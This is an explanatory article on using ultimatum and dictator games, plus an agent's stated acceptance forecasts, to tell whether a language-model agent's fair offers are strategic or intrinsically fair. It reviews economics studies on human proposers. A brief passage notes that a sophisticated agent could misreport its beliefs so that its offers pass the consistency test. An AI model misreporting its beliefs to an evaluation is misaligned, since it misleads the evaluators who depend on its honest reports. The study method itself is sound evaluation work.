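# Testing whether AI agents' fair offers are best responses to their own beliefs about partners

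## Why can't an offer alone reveal its motive?

Experimental economists study fairness by having people divide money under fixed rules. Their best-known tool is the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze brought into the laboratory in 1982. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. The players are normally anonymous and meet only once, so neither can build a reputation or take revenge later.

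A proposer who offers half may care about an equal outcome, or may expect the responder to reject anything less. Both explanations are also possible when the proposer is a language model. One way to tell them apart is to ask the proposer how likely the responder is to accept each possible offer, then check whether the offer it made has the highest expected payoff under those forecasts.

### The two games

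Suppose that both players care only about money, and that each knows this about the other. A responder offered $1 out of $10 will take it, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount the rules allow. This is backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. The prediction depends on what the proposer knows as well as what the proposer wants, because a selfish proposer who doubts that the responder is selfish has no particular reason to offer the minimum.

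In ultimatum games played in industrial societies, the most common offer is half, the average is between 40 and 50 percent, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent, according to Henrich's (2000) summary of the evidence. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 percent on average and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. A responder who rejects $2 gives up $2 to leave the proposer with nothing. Because responders may do this, even a proposer who wants only money has a good reason to avoid a low offer.

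The dictator game has the same rules as the ultimatum game, except that the second player must accept whatever the proposer gives. A proposer who cares only about money therefore gives nothing, whatever the other player is like. Robert Forsythe and colleagues saw in 1994 that comparing the two games tests whether fairness alone drives offers, because if it did, people should offer as much in one as in the other. A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, compared 96 results from ultimatum games with 144 from dictator games, all played anonymously for real money. The mean offer was 41.5 percent in the ultimatum game and 25.3 percent in the dictator game. The estimated gap was almost 17 percentage points in the countries where the World Bank ranked business easiest to conduct, but under 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero where business was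 hardest.

These group averages suggest that many people give something even when the responder can't reject the offer, and that in richer countries the threat of rejection adds a good deal more. They do not identify the motive behind any one proposer's even split. The meta-analysis excluded studies in which subjects had already played another game, so its two averages come from different people and can't show what a given ultimatum proposer would have offered if the responder couldn't reject it.

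### Beliefs and motives

A proposer's belief here is the probability it assigns to the responder accepting each possible offer. The expected payoff of an offer is the amount the proposer would keep multiplied by the probability of acceptance. A best response is the choice with the highest expected value, given a belief about the partner and a stated measure of value.

Suppose a proposer with $10 is certain that the responder would accept $5, but thinks $3 has a 60 percent chance of being accepted and $1 a 20 percent chance. The expected payoff is $5 from offering $5, $4.20 from offering $3 (a 60 percent chance of keeping $7) and $1.80 from offering $1. Of these three offers, the even split is the best response for a proposer who cares only about money. If the proposer instead thought $3 had a 90 percent chance of being accepted, that offer's expected payoff would be $6.30, and offering $5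 would mean giving up $1.30 on average.

A proposer may make a fair offer because it expects the responder to reject a lower one (strategic fairness) or because it values the fair outcome itself (intrinsic fairness). Much of the economic literature models intrinsic fairness as inequity aversion, a dislike of having less or more than the other player. A proposer who dislikes having more will share even without the threat of rejection, while a responder who dislikes having less will reject a low offer, which gives selfish proposers a reason to offer more.

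A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected payoff, and often to one with a somewhat higher expected payoff. Such a person might take the certain $5 over the gamble worth $6.30 even if they don't care how the responder fares. *Social preferences across different populations* notes that a risk-averse proposer may add a safety margin to the offer. An offer above the payoff-maximising one therefore does not prove intrinsic fairness.

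People may have either motive. Fehr and Charness (2024) surveyed the experimental evidence and concluded that a large majority of subjects have social preferences (they care about what others get, or about how others treat them), while a minority are purely self-interested. This is useful background for interpreting human proposers' offers, but it can't reveal the motive behind any single offer, and it provides no starting point for interpreting offers from AI agents.

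The distinction matters in practice for AI agents because strategic fairness should disappear when the agent stops expecting punishment, while intrinsic fairness should remain. A developer who has only seen an agent make even offers to partners who can refuse them has no evidence about which kind of fairness it is, and so no good grounds for predicting how the agent will treat a partner who must accept whatever it offers. The developer can check this with the dictator game, where the partner cannot refuse, or with the agent's own forecasts of how its partner will respond, which bear on the offer the developer observed.

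### Manski's identification problem

Economists call a quantity identified when the available data and assumptions are enough to determine it. Manski (2002) argued in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* that offers alone do not identify a proposer's preferences. An offer depends on both what the proposer wants and what the proposer expects, and many different combinations of the two lead to the same offer.

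Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, worked through an example with six types of proposer. Each type has one of two sets of preferences. The money-only proposer wants the largest possible payoff. The fair-minded proposer values the two players' payoffs multiplied together, which is a strong form of fairness: the product is zero if either player gets nothing, and for a fixed sum it is largest at an even split. Each type also holds one of three beliefs, to which short names can be given:

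- Confident: the chance of acceptance starts at one half for an offer of nothing and rises steadily to certainty at an even split.
- Cautious: the chance starts at zero and reaches certainty at an even split. Below that point it equals the responder's share divided by the proposer's.
- Pessimistic: the chance equals the fraction of the sum on offer, so only an offer of everything is sure to succeed.

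Each proposer then chooses the offer with the highest expected value by its own standard.

| Belief | Money-only proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | one quarter | one half |
| Cautious | one half | one half |
| Pessimistic | one half | two thirds |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four care only about money. One of these two is the money-only proposer with the pessimistic belief, who expects an offer of a fraction *x* of the sum to be accepted with probability *x*. The proposer keeps 1 − *x* if the offer is accepted, so the expected payoff is *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is one half. An experimenter who took this offer as a sign of fairness would be wrong. Among pessimists, only the selfish type offers an even split, because the fair-minded type offers more.

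The table also shows that measuring a proposer's belief helps identify its motive only when the two motives lead to different offers. If the experimenter knows a proposer is confident, an offer of one quarter suggests that it is motivated by money, and an offer of one half suggests fairness. Knowing that the proposer is pessimistic is just as informative. But if the proposer holds the cautious belief, both types offer half, so the measurement does not distinguish them.

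Researchers have usually dealt with this problem by assuming that proposers already know how responders behave, which economists call rational expectations. *Social preferences across different populations* uses a version of this assumption, in which proposers correctly guess the distribution of responders' thresholds (the smallest offers they would accept) and are indifferent to risk. It concludes that a money-maximising proposer offers the average threshold. That conclusion doesn't follow in general, even if the assumptions hold. Suppose responders' thresholds are spread evenly between zero and half the sum. The average threshold is a quarter of the sum, but half of all responders would refuse that offer, so it earns the proposer 37.5 percent of the sum on average, whereas an even split earns 50 percent. The best offer depends on the chance of acceptance at every level, so a useful measure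 of belief has to cover the whole range of offers.

Manski thought the assumption of rational expectations implausible. A proposer trying to predict how strangers will respond faces the same difficulties of inference as the economist, usually with less data. The assumption is also somewhat circular. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out that when an experiment aims to learn what types of people there are, rational expectations credits the subjects with the knowledge the researcher lacks. That study drops the assumption for simple games of proposal and response, and finds that the data still place informative limits on the share of each type in the population, though they generally do not determine it exactly. Manski's own remedy was to ask people for their expectations as probabilities and analyse the answers alongside their choices.

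### What repeated offers add

A possible substitute for asking people about their motives is to observe more of their choices. Economists can learn a lot about shoppers' tastes from what they buy at different prices, and *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings* (Castillo, Cross and Freer, 2019) applied this method to bargaining. The study analysed the decisions of 83 Georgetown University undergraduates, who each played nine ultimatum games in both roles. The games differed in the sum at stake and the price of giving. In one game, the responder was offered three dollars for each dollar the proposer gave up; in another, the proposer had to give up five dollars to offer one. Proposers chose from 13 possible divisions in every game, and a random draw then determined which role and which game counted for payment.

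Castillo and colleagues asked whether a person's nine offers could all be best responses to some belief, without specifying the belief. Without any restrictions the answer would always be yes, so they imposed mild ones. The main one is quasi-monotonicity, which means that a player welcomes any change that raises both payoffs and raises the player's own by at least as much as the partner's. Such a player must prefer $14 for themselves and $7 for the partner to $10 for themselves and $5 for the partner. The condition doesn't determine whether the player would also prefer $12 each to the $10 and $5 split, because the partner gains more from that change. Purely selfish preferences satisfy the condition, and it is compatible with the standard models of inequity aversion.

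The restriction on beliefs is similar. Proposers must expect responders to have quasi-monotone preferences. If all such responders like one division better than another, proposers must consider it at least as likely to be accepted. Proposers must also prefer a higher chance of a good division to a lower one.

Castillo and colleagues derived a testable prediction from these assumptions, that a proposer should choose consistently from one budget to the next. Adding the same amount to both shares makes a division better for the proposer and no less acceptable to the responder, so a proposer always has a use for more money. A proposer who picks division A when B is available therefore should not pick B in another game where A would have left money to spare. The full condition, which also covers longer chains of choices, is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference.

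Of the 83 proposers, 94 percent either never violated it (69) or did so only by an arbitrarily small margin (nine). About 90 percent of 50,000 simulated proposers who chose at random failed the same check, so the students were evidently pursuing some goal consistently.

Passing the test does not show what a proposer wanted. It requires only that some admissible combination of preferences and beliefs would generate the nine offers, and a selfish proposer who fears rejection can pass as easily as a fair-minded one who does not. In a replication with 40 subjects at Texas A&M University, proposers offered $16.53 on average, against $10.91 at Georgetown, yet 95 percent of them passed with the same allowance for tiny violations. Castillo and colleagues inferred that the two populations had different preferences. That is a reasonable inference about the responders, since they knew exactly what they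 were accepting or refusing and those in Texas turned down higher offers. It does not follow for the proposers, because students who expect their classmates to reject more should offer more, whatever they think about fairness.

An experimenter also can't safely assume that all proposers hold the same belief about rejection. When Castillo and colleagues asked the Georgetown students about a split of $23 for the proposer and $3 for the responder, about 10 percent saw no chance of rejection and 6 percent were certain of it. For a proposer who cares only about money, this offer is excellent if rejection seems impossible and worthless if it seems certain. Even if the experimenter assumed that every proposer believed the true rejection rate, she would misjudge the motives of some who had a different rate in mind.

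## How is the test run and scored?

Economists first compared proposers' offers with their stated beliefs in experiments on people. The test for language models uses the same arithmetic but collects the offers and beliefs differently.

### Collecting offers and forecasts

*Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) provides a template. In its ultimatum game, proposers from a Dutch internet panel divided 1,000 points, worth €10, by choosing one of eight fixed splits. Each proposer then estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each split. A short fixed menu makes the test practical because the experimenter needs a forecast for every offer the proposer did not choose. The Dutch menu left out the even split so that proposers had to commit to more or less than half, but a test of why agents offer half must include it.

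For a language model, the experimenter writes the sum, the menu and a description of the partner into a prompt. The experimenter can adapt the prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), which assigns the model the role of proposer, explains what happens to the $100 if the responder accepts or rejects, and requests one amount in square brackets, which a program can easily read. That prompt lets the model name any amount, so the test would add the menu. The responder prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) includes a worked example in which the responder accepts $40 out of $100. Such an example helps explain the rules, but here it would also hint that $40 is acceptable, and could shift both the offer and the forecasts. It is safer to explain the rules without any amounts.

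Both papers also ask a model in the responder's role for the smallest amount it would accept. That answer can't replace a forecast of what a partner would accept, because it describes only the model's own behaviour. For example, a model that would accept $1 may still expect a person to refuse $20.

The offer prompt and the forecast prompt must describe the partner in the same words. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), a language model simulated responders given little more than the size of the offer and the two players' names. When the offer was $2 out of $10, simulated men accepted it from women 60 percent of the time on average, while simulated women accepted it from men 20 percent of the time. If names alone can matter this much, "another player" in one prompt and "a person" in the other may produce answers about different partners. The description should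 also state whether the partner is a human or an AI system and whether the agent and the partner will meet again.

The offer prompt should not tell the model to earn as much as it can. A model that then makes the payoff-maximising offer may only be following the instruction, and might make a different offer without it.

The experimenter runs the offer prompt many times, each time in a new conversation with no record of the earlier ones. Language models usually choose their words partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), so a single offer is one draw from a distribution. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use repeated sampling to estimate directly how often a model would choose each action. This is hard to do with people because they remember their last answer. Their study of medical decisions sampled 200 cases with five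 repetitions. A test with a single ultimatum game has only one case, so it can use all its repetitions on that case.

The model makes its forecasts in separate contexts from its offer, so neither can affect the other. In a shared conversation, a model that had offered $50 might state a low acceptance probability for $40 simply to be consistent. If it stated the probabilities first, it might use them to calculate an offer it would not otherwise have made. Bellemare and colleagues asked for beliefs after the choice, which kept the belief questions from influencing the choice, but the choice could still influence the stated beliefs.

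The drawback is that no offer is paired with its own forecast. For example, a model might expect a tough partner in half of its contexts and offer $50, then expect a lenient one in the other half and offer $20. Each offer might be the best response to what the model expected at the time, but at least one would look like a mistake when compared with the average forecast. The experimenter should therefore check how much the offers and forecasts vary before averaging them.

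The wording of the forecast question also affects the forecasts. Bellemare and colleagues asked for a number of people out of 100 because earlier research had found that people handle counts better than percentages. They asked some proposers how many people would accept each offer, and others how many would reject it. Proposers asked about acceptance implied lower acceptance rates than those asked about rejection. By the study's estimates, the wording moved the stated probability by about 11 percentage points either side of the midpoint for an offer of 300 points, but by only about 3 for an offer of 450. Because the acceptance wording lowers the forecasts for small offers most, it makes a nearly even split look like a better response than it is. An experimenter can use each wording in half of the contexts, report the difference and average the two. Averaging assumes that the two wordings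 err by equal amounts in opposite directions, as the Dutch study's correction did.

The agent estimates the probability that the partner would accept each offer separately, rather than naming the smallest offer the partner would accept and having all the probabilities derived from that. Among the Dutch responders, 43 percent refused the most generous offers as well as the meanest ones, so no single minimum describes what they would do.

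Experimenters often pay people for accurate forecasts. *Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compared five payment methods with asking for forecasts without payment, and found that paid forecasts predicted people's own behaviour better but were no more accurate than unpaid ones. Yamin and colleagues note that offering a language model a credible incentive is difficult, so the test has to ask for forecasts without one.

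### Calculating the forgone payoff

Let *S* be the sum, *x* the offer and *p*(*x*) the stated probability that the partner accepts it. The expected payoff of an offer is

EV(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × (*S* − *x*).

The payoff-maximising offer is the one on the menu with the highest EV. The forgone payoff is that offer's EV minus the EV of the offer the agent made. Both come from the agent's own probabilities, even if they are badly wrong about real partners. An agent that overestimates the risk of rejection can lose a great deal of money in practice and still have a forgone payoff of zero.

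In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Fudenberg and Levine (1997) estimated how much players lost by not playing as well as they could. Average losses were $0.03 to $0.64 per player, with stakes of $2 to $30. The study also allowed for cases where a poor choice was the best one given what the player had been able to learn about opponents. The forgone payoff is similarly calculated relative to what the player expected, but those expectations come from the player's own answers.

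Suppose two agents each divide $100 and can offer $0, $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50. Both offer $50, but they state different probabilities.

| Offer | A's acceptance probability | A's expected payoff | B's acceptance probability | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | .02 | $2.00 | .30 | $30.00 |
| $10 | .15 | $13.50 | .60 | $54.00 |
| $20 | .35 | $28.00 | .80 | $64.00 |
| $30 | .60 | $42.00 | .90 | $63.00 |
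| $40 | .85 | $51.00 | .95 | $57.00 |
| $50 | .98 | $49.00 | .99 | $49.50 |

Agent A's payoff-maximising offer is $40, which would earn $51 on average. It expects $49 from offering $50, so its forgone payoff is $2, or 4 percent of the $51. Agent B's payoff-maximising offer is $20, so its forgone payoff from offering $50 is $14.50, or 23 percent. The menu can leave out offers above $50 without affecting either result, because a proposer who offers $60 can earn at most $40.

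A's result depends heavily on the probability it stated for the $40 offer. If it had stated .80 instead of .85, that offer would be worth $48, and $50 would be its payoff-maximising offer. The $50 offer becomes the better one below about .82. Agents' stated probabilities probably aren't accurate to within three percentage points, so the experimenter can't say whether A passes or fails.

$50 would be B's best offer only if four of its probabilities were all lower: below .55 for $10, .62 for $20, .71 for $30 and .83 for $40. B's exact best offer is much less certain, because stating .78 instead of .80 for $20 would make it $30. That change would reduce B's forgone payoff only to $13.50, so the size of the forgone payoff is more informative than whether the offer exactly matches the best one.

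If an agent's offers vary between contexts, the experimenter calculates the forgone payoff for each offer and averages the results. An agent with B's forecasts that offers $50 four times out of five and $40 otherwise forgoes $13 on average. Averaging the offers first would give $48, which is not on the menu and has no forecast.

### Risk aversion and inequity aversion

An agent may forgo money because it dislikes risk or because it dislikes having more than its partner. Researchers can write each motive as a formula and calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the forgone money.

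A common formula for risk aversion gives a payoff of *y* the utility *y*^(1−*r*). When *r* is zero, the agent cares only about the expected payoff. As *r* rises towards one, it cares more about getting something and less about how much it gets. Agent A prefers offering $50 to offering $40 if .98 × 50^(1−*r*) is greater than .85 × 60^(1−*r*), which is true when *r* is above about 0.22. For Agent B, the threshold is about 0.77. An agent at A's threshold would value a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing at about $41, so mild risk aversion could explain A's offer. An agent at B's threshold would value the same coin flip at less than $5, so only extreme risk aversion could explain B's offer.

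The standard formula for inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For a player who receives *y* while the partner receives *z*, it is

*U* = *y* − α × max(*z* − *y*, 0) − β × max(*y* − *z*, 0).

The parameter α measures how much the player dislikes having less than its partner, and β measures how much it dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, less than one and no greater than α. A player with a β of 0.5 doesn't mind whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to a partner who has less.

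A proposer who offers half or less never gets less than the responder, so only β matters here. Rejection gives both players nothing and has a utility of zero, so the expected utility of an offer is *p*(*x*) × [(*S* − *x*) − β(*S* − 2*x*)]. For agent A, offering $40 is worth 51 − 17β and offering $50 is worth 49, so A prefers the even split once β is above about 0.12. Agent B prefers it once β is above about 0.39. As β rises, $40 is the last offer to become worse than $50 for B, even though $20 earns the most money on average, because the penalty for being ahead is larger at lower offers.

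Fehr and Schmidt also proposed a rough distribution of β among people, based mainly on experiments with students: 30 percent have a β of zero, 30 percent have 0.25 and 40 percent have 0.6. Under this distribution, 70 percent of people with A's forecasts and 40 percent of people with B's would offer $50, so neither offer would be surprising from a person. There is no reason to assume that the same distribution applies to language models.

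The test can't determine which of the two explanations is right. An agent's forecasts and its offer of $50 show only that it preferred $50 to the alternatives, which a high enough *r*, a high enough β, or many combinations of the two could explain. For example, if B has an *r* of 0.4 that applies to the whole of its Fehr–Schmidt utility, a β of only about 0.32 is enough. Collecting more forecasts would make these thresholds more precise but would not reveal the agent's actual *r* and β.

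Studies of people have the same problem. Bellemare and colleagues used an extended version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula to estimate inequity aversion from proposers' choices and stated beliefs. They did not also estimate risk aversion, because they expected the data would not allow accurate estimates. Some of the dislike of getting more than the other player that they measured could therefore be risk aversion.

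The dictator game can't always distinguish risk aversion from a dislike of being ahead. A risk-averse agent that cares only about its own payoff gives nothing when the partner can't refuse. But in the Fehr–Schmidt model, so does an agent with a β below 0.5, because it values a dollar for itself more than a dollar for its partner. With a β of 0.4, agent B would offer half in the ultimatum game because it dislikes being ahead, but would give nothing in the dictator game. A generous gift is evidence of intrinsic fairness, but giving nothing does not rule out a weaker form of it. A choice between lotteries with no second player would be more informative. If the choice is between a 98 percent chance of $50 and an 85 percent chance of $60, an agent that is only risk-averse should still choose the first, while one that only dislikes being ahead of a partner should switch to the second.

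### Sampling noise and mistakes

The offers and the average forecasts are both estimates from a limited number of samples, so the forgone payoff is uncertain as well. Bootstrapping is a simple way to measure this uncertainty. It repeats the calculation many times on random samples of the original data:

1. Draw a new set of offers at random from those the agent made, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a new set of forecasts in the same way. If the agent stated all six probabilities in one context, keep them together.
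3. Average the probabilities for each offer, then recalculate the expected payoffs, the best offer and the average forgone payoff.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval for the forgone payoff.

The experimenter should also report how often each offer came out best. Suppose A's forecasts for the $40 offer average .85, with a standard deviation of .10 between contexts, and its other forecasts hardly vary. The chance that a new average would fall low enough to make $50 the best offer is about 23 percent with five forecasts and about 5 percent with 25.

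The forgone payoff is also biased upward, and more careful resampling does not remove this bias. It can never be negative, and random error in the forecasts tends to make some offer look better than it is, so even an agent that always makes its best offer will appear to forgo something. One solution is to choose the best offer using half of the forecasts and measure the forgone payoff using the other half. The measured value can then be negative, and it should not be positive on average for an agent that makes its best offer.

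Bootstrapping is also misleading when every offer is the same. If a model offers $50 in all 100 contexts, every resample will contain only $50 offers, which suggests complete certainty, even though the model could make other offers up to about 3 percent of the time and still plausibly produce 100 identical ones. Resampling cannot detect an error that affects every forecast, such as one caused by asking about acceptance instead of rejection. To check for that, the experimenter has to change the wording and see whether the result changes.

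An agent may also want the highest payoff but sometimes fail to choose it. The logit choice rule allows for this by making better offers more likely without making them certain. The probability of choosing an offer is

*P*(*x*) = exp(EV(*x*)/λ) ÷ Σ exp(EV(*z*)/λ),

where the sum covers every offer *z* on the menu and λ measures how error-prone the agent is. When λ is close to zero, the agent nearly always makes the payoff-maximising offer. When λ is very large, it chooses almost at random. Small losses are common under this rule and large ones are rare.

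When λ is $5, an agent with A's forecasts offers $40 in 54 percent of cases, $50 in 36 percent and $30 in 9 percent. An agent with B's forecasts offers $50 in only 2 percent of cases, so a single even split would be hard to explain as a mistake by B, though it would be unremarkable from A.

Repeated even splits are harder to explain for both. Under the logit rule, the payoff-maximising offer is always the most likely one, and with A's forecasts no value of λ makes the agent offer $50 more than 37 percent of the time. If A offers $50 in almost every context, random mistakes in choosing can't explain it, but a small error in its stated probability for $40 could, because $50 would then be its best offer.

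An experimenter with enough samples can replace the expected payoff in the logit rule with the Fehr–Schmidt expected utility, and estimate β and λ together. Bellemare and colleagues used a version of this approach, adding random errors to each proposer's expected utility. This works because mistakes spread the offers out around the best one, while a dislike of being ahead raises the most common offer. Risk aversion raises it too, so the estimate of β still can't separate risk aversion from a dislike of being ahead.

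### What each result supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The offer is the payoff-maximising one, and stays so when the forecasts change a little | Compatible with strategic fairness | Intrinsic fairness, or a habit of offering half |
| The offer is above the payoff-maximising one, with a small forgone payoff (agent A) | Little either way | Strategic fairness with slightly inaccurate forecasts, mild risk aversion, mild inequity aversion |
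| The offer is above the payoff-maximising one, with a large forgone payoff (agent B) | Counts against pure payoff-seeking, if the agent can optimise and its forecasts are valid | Intrinsic fairness, strong risk aversion, or a habit of offering half |
| The offer is below the payoff-maximising one | Suggests that the agent can't optimise, likes risk or doesn't act on its stated forecasts | Which of these is the cause |

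A match between an agent's offer and the best response to its beliefs doesn't rule out intrinsic fairness. Fehr and Schmidt showed that a proposer whose aversion to being ahead (β) is above 0.5 offers half, whatever it believes about the responder's preferences. If that proposer also expects its partner to reject anything lower, its offer will maximise its payoff even though the threat of rejection didn't influence it.

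Risk aversion and a dislike of being ahead both push offers up when the agent expects higher offers to be accepted more often, so neither can explain an offer below the payoff-maximising one. If an agent with A's forecasts kept offering $20, it would forgo $23 each time without being either safer or fairer. An experimenter who sees this should doubt the agent's forecasts, or its ability to use them, before interpreting its even splits in other games.

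Yamin and colleagues object to assuming that a language model has any particular utility function, and their own tests avoid doing so. Their objection has less force against the forgone payoff, because pure payoff-seeking is the hypothesis the test is designed to reject. It does apply when the experimenter then uses a formula such as Fehr and Schmidt's to describe the agent's preferences.

A match also doesn't prove that the model believes its stated forecasts. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model that passes their tests behaves like some rational agent with the stated beliefs, but a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass. In the ultimatum game, an agent could make its even splits look strategic by stating low acceptance probabilities for every offer below half.

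## Did fear of rejection explain human proposers' fair offers?

Before economists had any record of what proposers expected, they judged proposers' motives by how responders actually behaved. If an even split earned proposers more on average than any lower offer, fear of rejection was enough to explain the even split. If a lower offer would have earned more, the proposer seemed to want something besides money.

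### Judging offers by actual rejections

To use this method, an experimenter measures how often responders accept each offer and multiplies that rate by the amount the proposer would keep. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* that students reject offers of 20 percent about half the time. Such an offer earns the proposer 40 percent of the sum on average, while an even split that every responder accepts earns 50 percent. A selfish student who knew these rates would not offer 20 percent.

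The best offer may differ from place to place. *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) reports bargaining and market experiments in four countries. The markets converged to the theoretical equilibrium in all four. Bargaining agreements differed from their equilibrium prediction everywhere, many pairs failed to agree, and the results varied between countries. An experimenter who compared only the offers might call one country's proposers fairer than another's when both groups were adapting to their own responders. Comparing each country's offers with its own rejection rates avoids that mistake.

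Henrich and colleagues later ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, where 564 pairs played for at least a day's wages. No society behaved as the selfish model predicts, but that alone doesn't show whether the proposers were unselfish or just expected low offers to be rejected.

Risk aversion could also have raised the offers. In *Estimating risk aversion from Ultimatum Game data*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004) estimated how risk-averse proposers in each society would have to be for their offers to be best responses. They fitted a curve to the society's rejections, then resampled the data to produce 10,000 slightly different curves, each representing what one proposer might have learned from past bargaining. For each level of risk aversion, they found the best offer on every curve, then chose the level whose offers most resembled the real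 ones. Their benchmark was the level Tversky and Kahneman had measured in experiments, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.19 in the formula *y*^(1−*r*).

These simulated proposers misjudge responders only because each has seen a limited sample, so their errors roughly cancel out. Real proposers may all err in the same direction. If everyone in a society overestimates how often low offers are rejected, an experimenter using this method will mistake their caution for risk aversion or fairness. The method uses no data on what proposers believe, so the experimenter has to assume that their forecasts are correct on average.

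### A Dutch experiment with stated beliefs

Bellemare and colleagues collected the missing data from an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. They contacted 1,410 members in March 2004, and 1,263 completed the experiment. They randomly assigned each person to a game and a role. The analysis covers 377 proposers and 335 responders in the ultimatum game, and 260 proposers in a dictator game with the same eight splits of 1,000 points. The responders stated in advance whether they would accept each split. Of the ultimatum proposers, 195 forecast how many people would accept each offer and 182 forecast how many would reject it. They were not paid for accuracy.

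The menu had no even split, so the fairest offers were 450 and 550 points. In the ultimatum game, 39 percent of proposers offered 450 and 53 percent offered 550. In the dictator game, 51 percent gave 450, 25 percent gave 550, and only 7 percent kept everything. The average offer was about 502 points in the ultimatum game and 437 in the dictator game. The responder's right to reject therefore raised the average offer by about 6.5 percent of the sum, much less than the gap of 16 percentage points between the averages in *Social preferences across different populations*. Because proposers were randomly assigned to the games, this is good evidence that most of the Dutch proposers' generosity did not depend on the threat of rejection.

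The table compares actual acceptance rates with the study's estimate of a typical proposer's belief, which lies halfway between the answers to the two wordings. The estimate is for women under 35 with little education, a low income and no job, but beliefs did not differ significantly between groups. The expected payoffs follow from these actual and believed acceptance rates.

| Offer | Proposers who chose it | Actual acceptance rate | Expected payoff at that rate | Typical belief | Expected payoff at that belief |
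|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% | 53 | 11% | 107 |
| 150 | 0.5% | 16% | 132 | 31% | 264 |
| 300 | 4% | 32% | 222 | 42% | 293 |
| 450 | 39% | 93% | 513 | 54% | 299 |
| 550 | 53% | 92% | 412 | 59% | 265 |

The typical proposer overestimated how often responders would accept low offers and greatly underestimated how often they would accept nearly even ones. This proposer expected about half of responders to refuse an offer of 450 points, but only 7 percent did.

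An offer of 450 would have earned proposers the most, given actual rejection rates. The 53 percent who offered 550 each gave up about 100 points, a fifth of what they could have earned. The loss falls to 34 points when it is calculated from proposers' typical belief about rejection. Fear of rejection therefore explains more of these offers than the older method, based on actual rejection rates, would suggest.

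Fear of rejection does much less to explain why so few people made low offers. A proposer with the typical belief would expect to earn only about five points less by offering 300 than by offering 450, so one who cared only about money would have had almost no reason to prefer 450. A slightly more optimistic one would have preferred 300. Yet proposers chose 450 about nine times as often as 300. The fear of rejection they reported was too weak to explain that difference by itself.

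Better forecasts would have made offers more even. *Actions and Beliefs* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2005), an earlier version of the study, simulated what proposers with the same preferences would have offered if they had known the actual acceptance rates. The simulated offers were more concentrated on 450 and 550 points than the real ones, which were more spread out because proposers were mistaken about responders.

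### Separating beliefs from preferences

Bellemare and colleagues didn't calculate a forgone payoff for each proposer. They fitted one statistical model to everyone's choices and forecasts together. It has five parts:

1. **Preferences.** A player who gets *y* while the partner gets *z* has the utility *y* − α₁*b* − α₂*b*² − β₁*a* − β₂*a*², where *b* is how far the player is behind and *a* is how far ahead (one of the two is always zero). The squared terms let the dislike of inequality grow faster or slower as the gap widens. Without them, this is the Fehr–Schmidt formula.
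2. **True beliefs.** The probability a proposer uses when choosing is a common value for each offer, adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, plus a personal level of optimism.
3. **Reported beliefs.** The probability a proposer states is the true one plus a shift caused by the wording of the question and a random reporting error.
4. **Choices.** The proposer multiplies the utility of each offer by its true acceptance probability and picks the best, with some random mistakes, as in the logit rule.
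5. **Correlations.** Unusually optimistic people may also be unusually averse to inequality, or unusually tolerant of it.

Inserting each proposer's stated probabilities directly into the fourth part would have been simpler. One obstacle was the wording effect, which distorted the stated beliefs but not the offers that came before them. For an offer of 300, a typical proposer asked about acceptances would say that 31 people out of 100 would accept it, while one asked about rejections would say that 47 would reject it, leaving 22 people unaccounted for.

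This is enough to reverse the conclusion about a proposer's motives. If the experimenter takes the acceptance answers at face value, an offer of 450 has the highest expected payoff, 283 points, and a proposer who makes it looks purely strategic. If the experimenter uses the rejection answers instead, the best offer is 150, with an expected payoff of 383 points. An offer of 450 then has an expected payoff of 315, so the proposer seems to be giving up 18 percent of the best expected payoff for the sake of fairness.

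Bellemare and colleagues suggest that proposers see a responder's gain from accepting a small offer as less important than the loss from rejecting it. They had earlier pointed to a more general finding, that people's estimates of the chances that something will and won't happen often add up to less than one. Both explanations fit the direction of the effect, but neither justifies placing the true belief exactly halfway between the two answers.

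The other obstacle was that beliefs and preferences may be correlated. Suppose people who strongly dislike getting more than their partner also tend to expect more rejections. They will make fair offers and state low acceptance probabilities, even if fear of rejection did not affect their choices. An experimenter who treats the stated beliefs as an independent cause will then overestimate the effect of fear. If fair-minded people instead expect fewer rejections than others, the experimenter will underestimate it.

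It is unclear whether optimists are more or less averse to being behind. The 2008 article describes them as less averse, but its table of estimates gives a correlation of +0.92 between optimism and this aversion, and the 2005 version also found a strong positive correlation. The correlation between optimism and the dislike of being ahead matters more for a proposer deciding whether to offer less than half. It was +0.63 in 2005 but −0.06 in 2008, which is too close to zero to distinguish from no relationship.

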